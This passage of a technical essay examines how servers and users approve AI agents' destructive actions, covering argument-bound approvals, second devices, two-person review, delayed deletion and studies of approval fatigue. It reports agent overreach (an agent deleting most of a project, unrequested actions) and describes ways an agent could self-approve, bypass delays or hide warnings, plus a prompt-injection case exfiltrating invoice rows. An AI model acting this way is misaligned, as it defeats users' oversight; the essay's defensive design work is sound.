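Several of the specification's rules for URL mode matter even more for approvals. The client must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it, and it must open the page where neither the client nor the model can read it. The link must not itself grant access. If opening the link were enough to approve the deletion, an agent could approve it by fetching the page.

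The server must also check that the person who opens the page is the person whose client made the request. The usual way is to compare the user signed in to the browser with the user behind the original request. In the specification's example, Alice starts connecting an outside account and tricks Bob into opening her link. Without the check, Bob's permission for his own account ends up attached to Alice's session. In the same way, Alice could send Bob a link to an approval page and trick him into approving a deletion he knows nothing about.

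MCP servers must not use URL mode to grant users access to the server itself. An approval page should therefore add a condition to actions the account can already take. Clicking "Approve" shouldn't give a read-only credential permission to delete.

### Volume 17 with a required approval

With these pieces, the cloud host can make the deletion of volume 17 depend on the user.

1. The client sends `delete_volume` with `volume_id: 17`. The host checks that the account may delete volumes, then saves the request as a pending action instead of running it.
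2. The host returns an `input_required` result with a link to its approval page.
3. The user opens the link and signs in. The host checks that this is the user whose client made the request.
4. The page shows the operation and its exact arguments from the saved record. None of the text comes from the agent.
5. The user presses "Approve". The host records an approval for this action and these arguments, valid once and for five minutes.
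6. The client sends the call again. The host compares it with the record, repeats its checks, deletes the volume and marks the approval as used.

After step 5, the host's record might look like this:

```json
{
  "user": "user_204",
  "action": "delete_volume",
  "arguments": { "volume_id": 17 },
  "volume_version": 8,
  "approved_at": "14:05:00",
  "expires_at": "14:10:00",
  "used": false
}
```

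The version number goes up whenever something about the volume changes that would matter to the decision. If a request *r* arrives at time *t*, the host deletes the volume only if it has an approval *a* that satisfies

user(*r*) = user(*a*), action(*r*) = action(*a*), arguments(*r*) = arguments(*a*), current version = version(*a*), *t* < expiry(*a*), and used(*a*) = false.

If any part of the condition fails, the host leaves the volume alone.

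| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The user approves, and the client retries within five minutes | The host deletes volume 17 and marks the approval as used |
| The client reports "accept", but the user never approved on the page | Volume 17 stays |
| The retry names volume 18 | The approval doesn't match, so the host starts a new request for volume 18 |
| Someone attaches volume 17 to a live service after the approval | The version has changed, so the host asks again |
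| The client sends the approved call a second time | The host refuses because the approval has been used |
| No one answers within five minutes | The pending action lapses and volume 17 stays |

Reusing an approval matters more for a payment than for a deletion. No one can delete the same volume twice, so reuse seems harmless here unless someone restores volume 17 from a backup and an agent repeats the old request. The host also has to check the approval and mark it as used in a single database operation. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrive together, the host could find the approval unused for both.

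The host has to judge which changes to a volume should raise its version number. If every write did, a busy database would invalidate each approval within a second, and nobody could delete the volume. But some changes have to count, or a user could approve deleting an idle volume and lose one that had since come into use. The host might count changes in what the volume is attached to, whether it has a backup, and whether it has gone from idle to active.

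Five minutes is also too short for an agent that works overnight. The host can set a long time limit for the user to answer and a short one for the agent to use the approval. The action doesn't run while the request is pending, so a long wait is fairly safe, but an unused approval becomes riskier as circumstances change. Cloudflare's workflows can wait months for an answer, and its example gives the approver seven days.

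### Keeping the approval out of the agent's hands

The approval protocol doesn't help if the agent's own credential can record an approval. The agent could then make the request, approve it and retry, which is no safer than letting it set `confirm: true` itself. The host therefore has to accept approvals only from a signed-in user session or another credential that the agent doesn't have.

In Cloudflare's sample code, the `approve` function takes the approver's name as an argument, and the sample button always passes "admin". A developer could easily copy the function without adding a check on the caller, and the log would then record whatever name the caller supplied. The MCP specification forbids servers from relying on a client-supplied user identity without verifying it.

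AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends separating the credentials. A workflow pauses and sends a one-time token to an approval application, where a reviewer makes a decision. The application, which holds the credentials needed to continue or stop the workflow, then acts on that decision. As long as only the workflow can delete volumes, every deletion needs a reviewer's approval.

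Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which the model writes a program that calls tools, has a similar pause. When the program reaches a tool that needs approval, the runtime saves the method and its arguments and stops. After approval, it runs the same program again, takes the results of completed calls from a log, and makes the approved call. The user therefore approves the call that will run. But the check is client-enforced, because in Cloudflare's example the agent's platform requires approval for a GitHub tool and GitHub itself doesn't.

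### Bank codes tied to amount and payee

European banks have to solve much the same problem for payments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), strong customer authentication combines at least two of three kinds of element: something only the customer knows, something only the customer has, and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. This produces a code that the bank may accept only once.

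For online payments, the regulation adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both, so that changing either one invalidates it. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering, because a correct code gives little protection if the payer saw a false amount.

The volume-17 protocol uses the operation and its arguments in place of the amount and the payee. Under the payment rules, the code for a batch of payments must be specific to the total and the named payees. An agent clearing out test data could likewise request one approval to delete volumes 12, 17 and 31, and adding a fourth volume would void it. This is much safer than approving the deletion of "old test data", which lets the agent decide what the phrase covers.

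The regulation lets banks skip the code for online payments of up to €30, within a running limit of €100 or five payments in a row, and for payees on the customer's trusted list. Creating or changing that list requires strong authentication. AWS's guidance similarly limits standing approvals for agents. Each one should cover a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource, and high-risk actions should either not qualify or need regular reconfirmation. AWS also warns against letting a language model that reads untrusted content decide which actions are risky.

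A merchant in the EU can sometimes take a payment without fresh authentication if the merchant starts it under an earlier agreement, as with a subscription. EU lawmakers are replacing the payment rules, and the text that EU governments adopted in October 2026 doesn't allow this exception for a purchase that an agent makes because the customer asked for it, according to *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026). It still allows the exception for payments under a standing mandate to the merchant itself. The European Parliament had not yet voted on that text in early November, so the 2018 regulation still applied, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026).

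Dynamic linking can't stop a customer from approving a payment to a criminal. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, a news agency report on the October vote, describes one fraud that the new rules target, in which someone poses as the customer's payment provider and talks them into making a payment. The code still matches the amount and the payee because the customer approved both. Tying an approval to volume 17 likewise can't stop a user from approving a harmful action if they don't know what the volume holds.

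### Approval on a separate device

An approval can also come through a different device from the one the agent uses. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), usually called CIBA, defines a standard for this. In one of its examples, a customer uses a phone to authorize a payment at a shop's terminal.

The application sends an approval request identifying the user directly to an identity provider, the service that manages the user's login. The provider returns a reference number and contacts the user on another device, often a phone. If the user approves, the application receives an access token, which it can present to the service that carries out the action. The request never passes through the user's browser, so an agent that controls the browser cannot approve it there.

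A CIBA request can include a short "binding message", written by the application, that appears on both devices so that the user can match the question on the phone to the request that caused it. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, a blog post from a company that sells login software, applies CIBA to an agent that trades stocks. In its sample code, the agent's application writes the message asking the user to approve the trade, but the permission it requests is `example:trade`, which doesn't specify the stock or the amount. Unless the trading service checks those details some other way, the user could approve buying ten shares and the application could use the token to buy a thousand.

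The post argues that even a compromised agent couldn't take sensitive actions without a person's approval. That is true only if the trading service requires the token from the phone, but the sample only adds a check around the tool inside the agent's application. To match the bank rules, the identity provider or the trading service would have to write the message from the actual order and tie the token to that order.

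A phone also isn't always a separate device. Many people do their banking on the same phone that produces their codes, and the EU regulation requires banks to reduce the risk from a compromised device, for example by running the authentication software in an isolated environment. An agent that controls the user's phone raises the same concern.

### A second person

For the most damaging actions, a server can require approval from two people. This is the separation of privilege that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, with a different person holding each key. An agent that has taken over one user's browser would still need the other person's approval.

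The server has to make sure that the two approvals come from two people. Cloudflare's sample for multiple approvers rejects a second approval from the same user ID, but again the caller supplies the ID. Without a login check, one program could send two IDs and count as two people. The second approver also can't use the first person's MCP link, because the server has to check that whoever opens the link is the user who started the request. The server therefore needs another way to reach the second person, such as an email or an approval queue.

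The second person can add knowledge as well as security. A database administrator may know that volume 17 holds customer records when the user who asked for the cleanup doesn't. But a colleague who knows no more than the user will see the same number 17, and each may assume that the other has checked it. AWS advises naming backup reviewers and setting a time limit, after which the system normally blocks the action. Waiting for two people is still a heavy burden for everyday work, so two-person approval suits deleting a production database much better than removing a test file.

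### Delayed deletion

A server can instead carry out the request without approval but leave time to undo it. The host detaches volume 17, tells the owner, and keeps the data for a fixed period before erasing it. Railway's 48-hour delay works roughly like this.

If no one responds, a host that requires prior approval keeps the volume, while one that only delays the deletion eventually destroys the data. But a delay lets people see the consequences instead of having to predict them from a prompt. If the customer records disappear from a live booking system, someone will probably notice within the hour, even if nobody knew that volume 17 held them.

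The two methods also work well together because they tend to fail for different reasons. Let *c* be the chance that the user catches a mistaken deletion at the prompt, and *d* the chance that someone notices it before the delay ends. If the two are independent, the chance of losing the data is

(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*).

With *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.8, for example, the host loses the data in 10 percent of mistaken deletions, compared with 50 percent if it relies on the prompt alone. The delay is least useful for data that people rarely open. A company might not notice for months that its tax archive is gone, so *d* would be close to zero for a 48-hour window.

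The host has to protect the delay from the agent too. If the agent can call a second operation that erases deleted volumes immediately, it can bypass the delay, so that operation needs its own approval. The notice to the owner should also go somewhere the agent doesn't manage, because an agent that tidies the owner's inbox could archive the warning.

Delay works only for actions that a server can reverse. A server can't recall a message that someone has read or leaked data that someone has copied, although a mail service could hold messages for a few minutes before sending them. Delay also doesn't prevent the outage between the deletion and the recovery. And some deletions should be immediate, such as removing a password that someone published by mistake.

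### What a required approval can't establish

A server can verify that an approval came from the right account, matched the right arguments and arrived in time, but it can't directly observe whether a person gave it. An agent that operates the user's signed-in browser may be able to press the button on the approval page. MCP's rule that the model must not see the page doesn't prevent this, because the rule applies only to the client that opens the link.

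The server can make it harder for an agent to approve its own actions by requiring something the agent doesn't have, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a separate phone. A code sent by email is a poor choice if the agent can read the user's mail. A stronger login doesn't help if the user signs in and then hands the browser back to the agent with the approval page still open.

The description on the page may mislead the user even when every argument is exact. The host can show the volume's own name instead of the agent's description, but someone may have named the volume "old-test-data" two years ago and stored customer records on it since. An attacker who can rename volumes can also choose the name the user sees. Some arguments, such as a long shell command, are hard for anyone to judge. Tying the approval to the command ensures that the host runs exactly that command, even if the user couldn't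 tell what it would do. Deciding what the approval screen should show is a separate design problem.

Finally, the user can still approve without thinking, and the server will enforce a careless approval like any other.

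## Whether people refuse dangerous actions when asked

A server that waits for approval prevents dangerous actions only if the user sometimes refuses. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 testers saw a dangerous command in an ordinary permission prompt, and 910 of them approved it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The testers were paid professionals whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and separate from their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The replacement changed only the displayed text, so the dangerous command could not run.

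A total of 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused dangerous commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

With this many testers, chance could move the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way. The setting is a bigger concern, because testers lost nothing if their environment was wiped, so approving everything may have been a sensible way to finish the job. Knowing about the evaluation could also have made them more careful, or more eager to finish. Anthropic, which ran the study, sells the classifier that performed better, and published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default.

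The testers also lacked the knowledge that only users have about their own work. A tester in an unfamiliar project can't recognize the folder that holds the only copy of something. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier for a classifier to catch, but auto mode did far worse on the deliberately ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote.

At least some testers seem to have recognized the danger, since they refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while Claude Code users refuse only 3 percent of prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is possible, though unlikely, that they refused 13.6 percent of all prompts at random.

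Approval fatigue may well explain the fall in the refusal rate from 17 to 5 percent. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognize. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, they would make up more of the late group, and the refusal rate would fall without anyone getting tired. In any case, fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because 83 percent of testers would still have approved if everyone had refused at the early rate.

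### What the tester added to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the tester alone stopped 6. The remaining numbers follow from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If commands had run only when both the classifier and the tester allowed them, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. The 0.6-point gain would have required someone to answer every prompt.

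If the two made their mistakes independently, testers would have refused the same share of the 116 commands that the classifier missed as they did of all commands:

116 × (143 / 1,053) ≈ 16.

The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of those it caught. If every trial used a different command, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. So the testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, perhaps because some dangerous commands look ordinary to anyone who reads only the text. But the vendor may have used a few commands repeatedly. The 116 misses could then come from one or two commands, and the overlap would be little evidence about others.

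The overlap matters because two checks protect much better when they fail for different reasons, as a confirmation prompt and a 48-hour deletion delay tend to. A person and a classifier that both judge a line of shell code are more likely to fail for the same reasons. Their failures would probably overlap less on actions that are wrong for reasons only the user knows, but this experiment didn't include such actions.

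The order of the two checks matters even more. Suppose the classifier only flags commands and the user makes the final decision. If users answered as these testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 flagged commands, and only 13.0 percent of all the dangerous commands would be stopped. A warning from the classifier would presumably make people more careful, but nobody measured that here. Auto mode similarly hands decisions to the user when it returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row, although people did far worse than the classifier in Anthropic's own test.

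The classifier is still not safe by itself. Willison points out that it would have let 11 percent of the commands through, and 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both the classifier and the tester.

### A test in which people refused more often

People aren't always this compliant. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which eleven were necessary for its tasks and seven were overreach, which nobody had asked for. One group of 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. They refused 59.6 percent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions, so most of the actions they refused were overreach.

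Approval depended heavily on the action. Of the people asked, 88 percent approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, 35 percent approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, and 21 percent approved a public post saying that the user was traveling. Some of these approvals are hardly mistakes, since many people would be glad if an assistant checked their flight without being told to.

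The two experiments differ in too many ways to say what explains the gap between 59.6 and 13.6 percent. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount. Yan's participants only had to judge prompts, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done. 7 of Yan's 18 actions deserved some suspicion, compared with one swapped prompt in a session that could include more than 50. Yan preregistered the study and had no product to promote, but the participants spent only about 11 minutes on one scripted day, with no real money or data at stake.

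Yan's results for the other two groups don't clearly support the idea that people refuse more when prompts are rarer. For 44 participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all the overreach, for the person to decide. They refused 53.9 percent of the overreach, which is no improvement, although even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Another 35 participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that those rules sent back to them. All three groups felt about equally in control.

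### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic suggests that many of the Claude Code users who approve 97 percent of their prompts are clicking by reflex. They may be, but the rate can't show it. Let *q* be the share of prompts that a user should refuse, *h* the chance that the user refuses one of those, and *f* the chance that the user refuses a harmless one. The overall refusal rate is then

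*R* = *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *f*.

Here *R* is 3 percent. If 3 percent of the prompts are dangerous, a perfect user, who refuses all of those and no others, would produce this rate. If only one in a thousand is dangerous, a user who refuses 3 percent at random would also produce it, while catching almost none of the dangerous ones. In that case, a perfect user would approve 99.9 percent, more than real users do. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99 percent of requests in one illustration, but that rate alone doesn't prove that it wasn't checking them.

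Measuring *h* requires knowing which prompts are dangerous, so Anthropic's swapped command is more informative about *h* than millions of ordinary approvals.

Users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, so they are willing to say no. But that rate is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command, because a plan arrives before work starts, when the user has nothing to do but read it.

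The approval rate also leaves out everyone who has turned the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start without them. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 62 percent had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Users can't refuse an action at a prompt they never see, so the experiment's 13.6 percent applies only to people whose prompts are still on.

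According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises as they use it more. The increase could reflect carelessness or justified trust. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped answering prompts because they would rather watch the work and step in.

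### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one kind of action without looking closely. For each kind of action, a minority said this, ranging from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services.

Even among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agent writes, 61 percent often approve some kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers is 67 percent, and the difference could easily be chance. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes a database may leave no trace in the finished code.

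Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts, but the gap remained when they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. These findings are self-reported by volunteers and paid panelists, and they don't establish causes.

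Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

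However, 76.6 percent of survey respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. If that were true of Anthropic's testers, more than 13.6 percent should have refused a clearly dangerous command. Perhaps people overstate their care in surveys, or perhaps they do check deletions more carefully in their own projects but not in someone else's test environment. Neither study shows which explanation is right.

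People can also pay attention and still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. Anthropic's vendor recorded only whether each tester approved, so some of the 910 may have read the command and misunderstood it. Showing fewer prompts would help people who are tired of reading them, but it wouldn't help people who can't tell what a command does.

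### The user's part in 290 reports

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated harm. They traced causes to the model in 168 reports, the program around it in 218, and the user's review in 105. Many reports have more than one cause.

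In 80 of the 105, the user had approved actions in advance, typically by switching on a mode without prompts. No one answered a prompt badly in those cases, because there was no prompt to answer. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

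The 105 reports therefore describe missing prompts far more often than careless answers. They can't show how often people miss a dangerous action, because users who refuse a bad deletion have nothing to report. But they suggest that prompts lead people to switch them off. Zhong and colleagues describe users who accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. A safeguard switched off for one job can also stay off for the next. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

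### Earlier research on warnings and consent

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something the more often it recurs. Researchers were studying it long before AI agents existed, and the best historical evidence comes from browser warnings.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million security warnings that people saw during normal browsing in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 9 to 23 percent of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites. The browsers also showed SSL warnings when they couldn't confirm that they had a secure connection to the real site, and users clicked through 33 percent of these in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome.

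Wang and colleagues compare agent prompts to browser security, where they say users click through over 90 percent of SSL warnings without reading them. The field data don't support a figure that high. Some older laboratory studies found click-through rates of 90 percent or more, but they tested warnings that browsers have since replaced.

Akhawe and Felt did find signs of habituation. Users clicked through the most common kind of SSL error more often and faster than any other. About half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the rarer expired-certificate errors. False alarms probably contributed. Warnings about malicious sites were almost always right, but an earlier study had found that configuration errors set off false warnings on 20 percent of the thousand most popular SSL sites. Agent permission prompts resemble SSL warnings because nearly all of them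 concern harmless actions, so users learn that approving is usually correct.

The browser research also gives an idea of how much the artificial setting could have distorted the result of Anthropic's experiment. In one laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt review, more than 40 percent of participants said that the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to complete the task. In another, 53 percent of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, but only 36 percent of those using their own passwords did. Approvals of dangerous commands may not shrink in the same proportion when people work on their own projects, but if they did, they would drop from 86 to 59 percent, which is still a majority.

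The design of a warning also affected whether people heeded it. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote Chrome's warning in simple language, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and moved the unsafe choice behind a link marked "Advanced". After Google released the new version, the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37 to 62 percent. Comprehension remained low for every wording they tested, so the design worked by steering people toward the safe answer. This approach is harder to use for an agent, because it would also steer users into refusing a lot of useful work.

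Studies of consent dialogs show that habits carry over from one kind of prompt to another. *Trained to accept?* varied a dialog shown to 80,000 users of a privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent. The likely explanation is that years of software license agreements had taught people to accept anything that looked like one. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested the position, choices and wording of cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) randomized cookie banners and found that putting options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people toward those that were easier to reach.

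Permission requests on Android phones follow the same pattern. Salerno and colleagues summarize studies that found users paid limited attention to the requests, had a limited understanding of them, and had preferences that depended on the context. Those requests were simpler than an agent's because they concerned access to something familiar, such as the phone's contacts, rather than a command the agent had just written.

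### A model of the tiring reviewer

If every prompt uses up some attention, then asking about more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this. A program scores each of an agent's actions for risk, allows those below a threshold, and sends the rest to a reviewer. After answering *n* prompts, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

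*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 prompts, 60 percent after 45, and 20 percent from 65 onward.

Lowering the threshold gives the reviewer a chance to stop dangerous actions that would otherwise have run automatically, but it also sends the reviewer more harmless ones, which leave less attention for the rest. Suppose five dangerous actions are still to come, and the reviewer is in the range where each prompt lowers the catch rate by two percentage points. One extra prompt then reduces the expected number of later catches by 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. If the reviewer currently catches 60 percent of dangerous actions, the extra prompt is worth sending only if its action has more than a 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 17 percent chance of being dangerous.

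Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions and compared the best threshold with sending everything to the reviewer.

| Capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

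An attacker could exploit the same effect by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a cautious program that sends 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. With a program that sends only 26 percent, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

These numbers describe an assumed reviewer, not real people. Turan acknowledges that he chose the shape of the curve instead of fitting it to data. He also labeled the actions himself and counted two-thirds of them as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The reviewer's attention never recovers, even after a break. The model does show that more prompts are safer only if attention doesn't decline, or declines slowly enough.

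Anthropic's testers refused less often as the number of prompts grew, as in Turan's model, but their refusal rate started at 17 percent, whereas the model's fresh reviewer catches everything. If real people start that low, a better threshold can't help much, because reviewers have little attention to preserve. The model looks more relevant to Yan's participants, who refused more than half of the overreach, though nobody knows how they would have done after 50 prompts.

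### A field trial that would settle it

Evidence is lacking on how people answer prompts about their own work over weeks, when they have something to lose. A company with a widely used coding agent could collect it by randomly assigning consenting users to three groups. The first would get a prompt for every action that changes something. The second would have only the classifier. The third would have the classifier and a prompt for a short list of serious actions, such as deleting stored data or changing a live system.

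The researchers would occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous command that can't run, as in Anthropic's experiment, but they would do so at random moments to separate the effect of fatigue from differences between users. The swaps would have to be rare, or users would learn to watch for them. Some of the commands should be recognizable as dangerous by anyone, and others only by someone who knows the project, such as a command to delete a folder that holds the user's only copy of something. The researchers would also record how often people refuse harmless actions and how long they look at each prompt. For the classifier-only group, they could run the same commands through the classifier without showing anyone a prompt.

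Users who turn their prompts off should still count in the group they were assigned to. If constant prompts drive a quarter of people to switch them off, the measured effect of constant prompts should include that.

Measuring refusals wouldn't take many people. The trial would need about 530 swapped prompts per group, each shown to a different user, to have the usual 80 percent chance of distinguishing a refusal rate of 13.6 percent from one of 20 percent. Actual damage is much rarer, so measuring it would take more sessions. If serious harm occurred in one session per thousand, the trial would need about 47,000 sessions per group to detect a drop by half, which is feasible for a product with millions of sessions. People who don't know which group a session came from should grade the damage. Because the company has a stake in the answer, outside researchers should run the analysis and publish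 the plan beforehand.

If people who see only a few prompts a week refuse most of the dangerous actions, Anthropic's 13.6 percent refusal rate is mainly the result of showing too many prompts in a setting where nothing was at stake, and asking selectively is worth keeping. If they still approve five out of six, showing fewer prompts won't be enough to make the user's answer a reliable check.

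## Whether better prompts lead to better decisions

If people approve most dangerous commands even early in a session, one response is to stop relying on their answers, and another is to redesign their task. Mitchell and colleagues favor redesigning the task and keeping a person in charge. They think "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the task in its present form wears down the attention and skill it depends on.

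Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases that still need them. She called this the irony of automation. A developer who approves an agent's commands all day writes fewer commands, and may gradually get worse at spotting a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim. They don't show that this has happened. Much of their evidence for lost skill comes from other settings, such as essay writing with a chatbot, or from people's own reports.

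Their proposals fall into six groups. The examples here apply them to the storage cleanup.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user writes down which data should go before seeing the agent's choice |
| Decision design | The agent presents its deletions as one batch, after ordinary code has checked for backups |
| Behavioral monitoring | The company occasionally plants a bad deletion to see whether the user notices |
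| Training and exercises | The user sometimes does the cleanup without an agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and swap tasks |
| Role design | The approver has the right expertise and nothing to gain from saying yes |

Planted errors would work like the swapped command in the study of coding testers. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the data to judge its staff. The proposals on workload and roles also require an organization to carry them out. Someone clearing out their own storage has no colleague to swap with and always gains from finishing the job.

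Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. The second is that better tools would solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that explanations can also mislead people and that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They doubt this because developers who train agents on people's preferences would be relying on the same fatigued judgment. This last reply is less convincing for routine mistakes, because GPT-6 Astra had few bad outcomes even without a confirmation policy, and asking the user improved its results only slightly.

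The position paper acknowledges that people may dislike systems that curb overreliance. This could be a serious obstacle, because many users already switch their prompts off. The paper doesn't test its proposals on people supervising agents, but other researchers have tested several similar changes.

### What the prompt shows

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note with planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

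*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show what an ordinary prompt leaves out. The agent may use the email tool, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A user who carefully checked all three would still approve the request. It is forbidden only because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier. Binding the approval to the exact recipient and attachment wouldn't help, because those are the ones the user approved.

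Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts. The conventional one briefly described the next action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also quoted the user's original instruction and listed everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The fourth, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but connected them. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The user still had to compare this statement with the instruction above it to see that the action broke the rule.

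The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each design. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension answers correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
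| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points from the conventional prompt to the log, and by another 8.3 points from the log to the ledger, which organized the same facts. The second drop is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. They also had not preregistered the analysis.

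Harmless approvals also fell, from 110 of 120 to 103. People who simply became more suspicious would refuse more of everything, so the fall in unsafe approvals doesn't by itself show better judgment. A standard measure from psychology separates the two effects:

*d*′ = *z*(share of unsafe requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve. A person who refuses both kinds equally often scores zero, however suspicious they are. The four designs score about 1.26, 1.45, 1.60 and 1.77, in the order of the table. So the volunteers did get better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, although with 20 people per design the scores are rough.

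Even with the ledger, participants approved about one in four unsafe requests. The ledger gave no advantage over the log when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each design, perhaps because a single sentence can't explain a chain that passes through several files.

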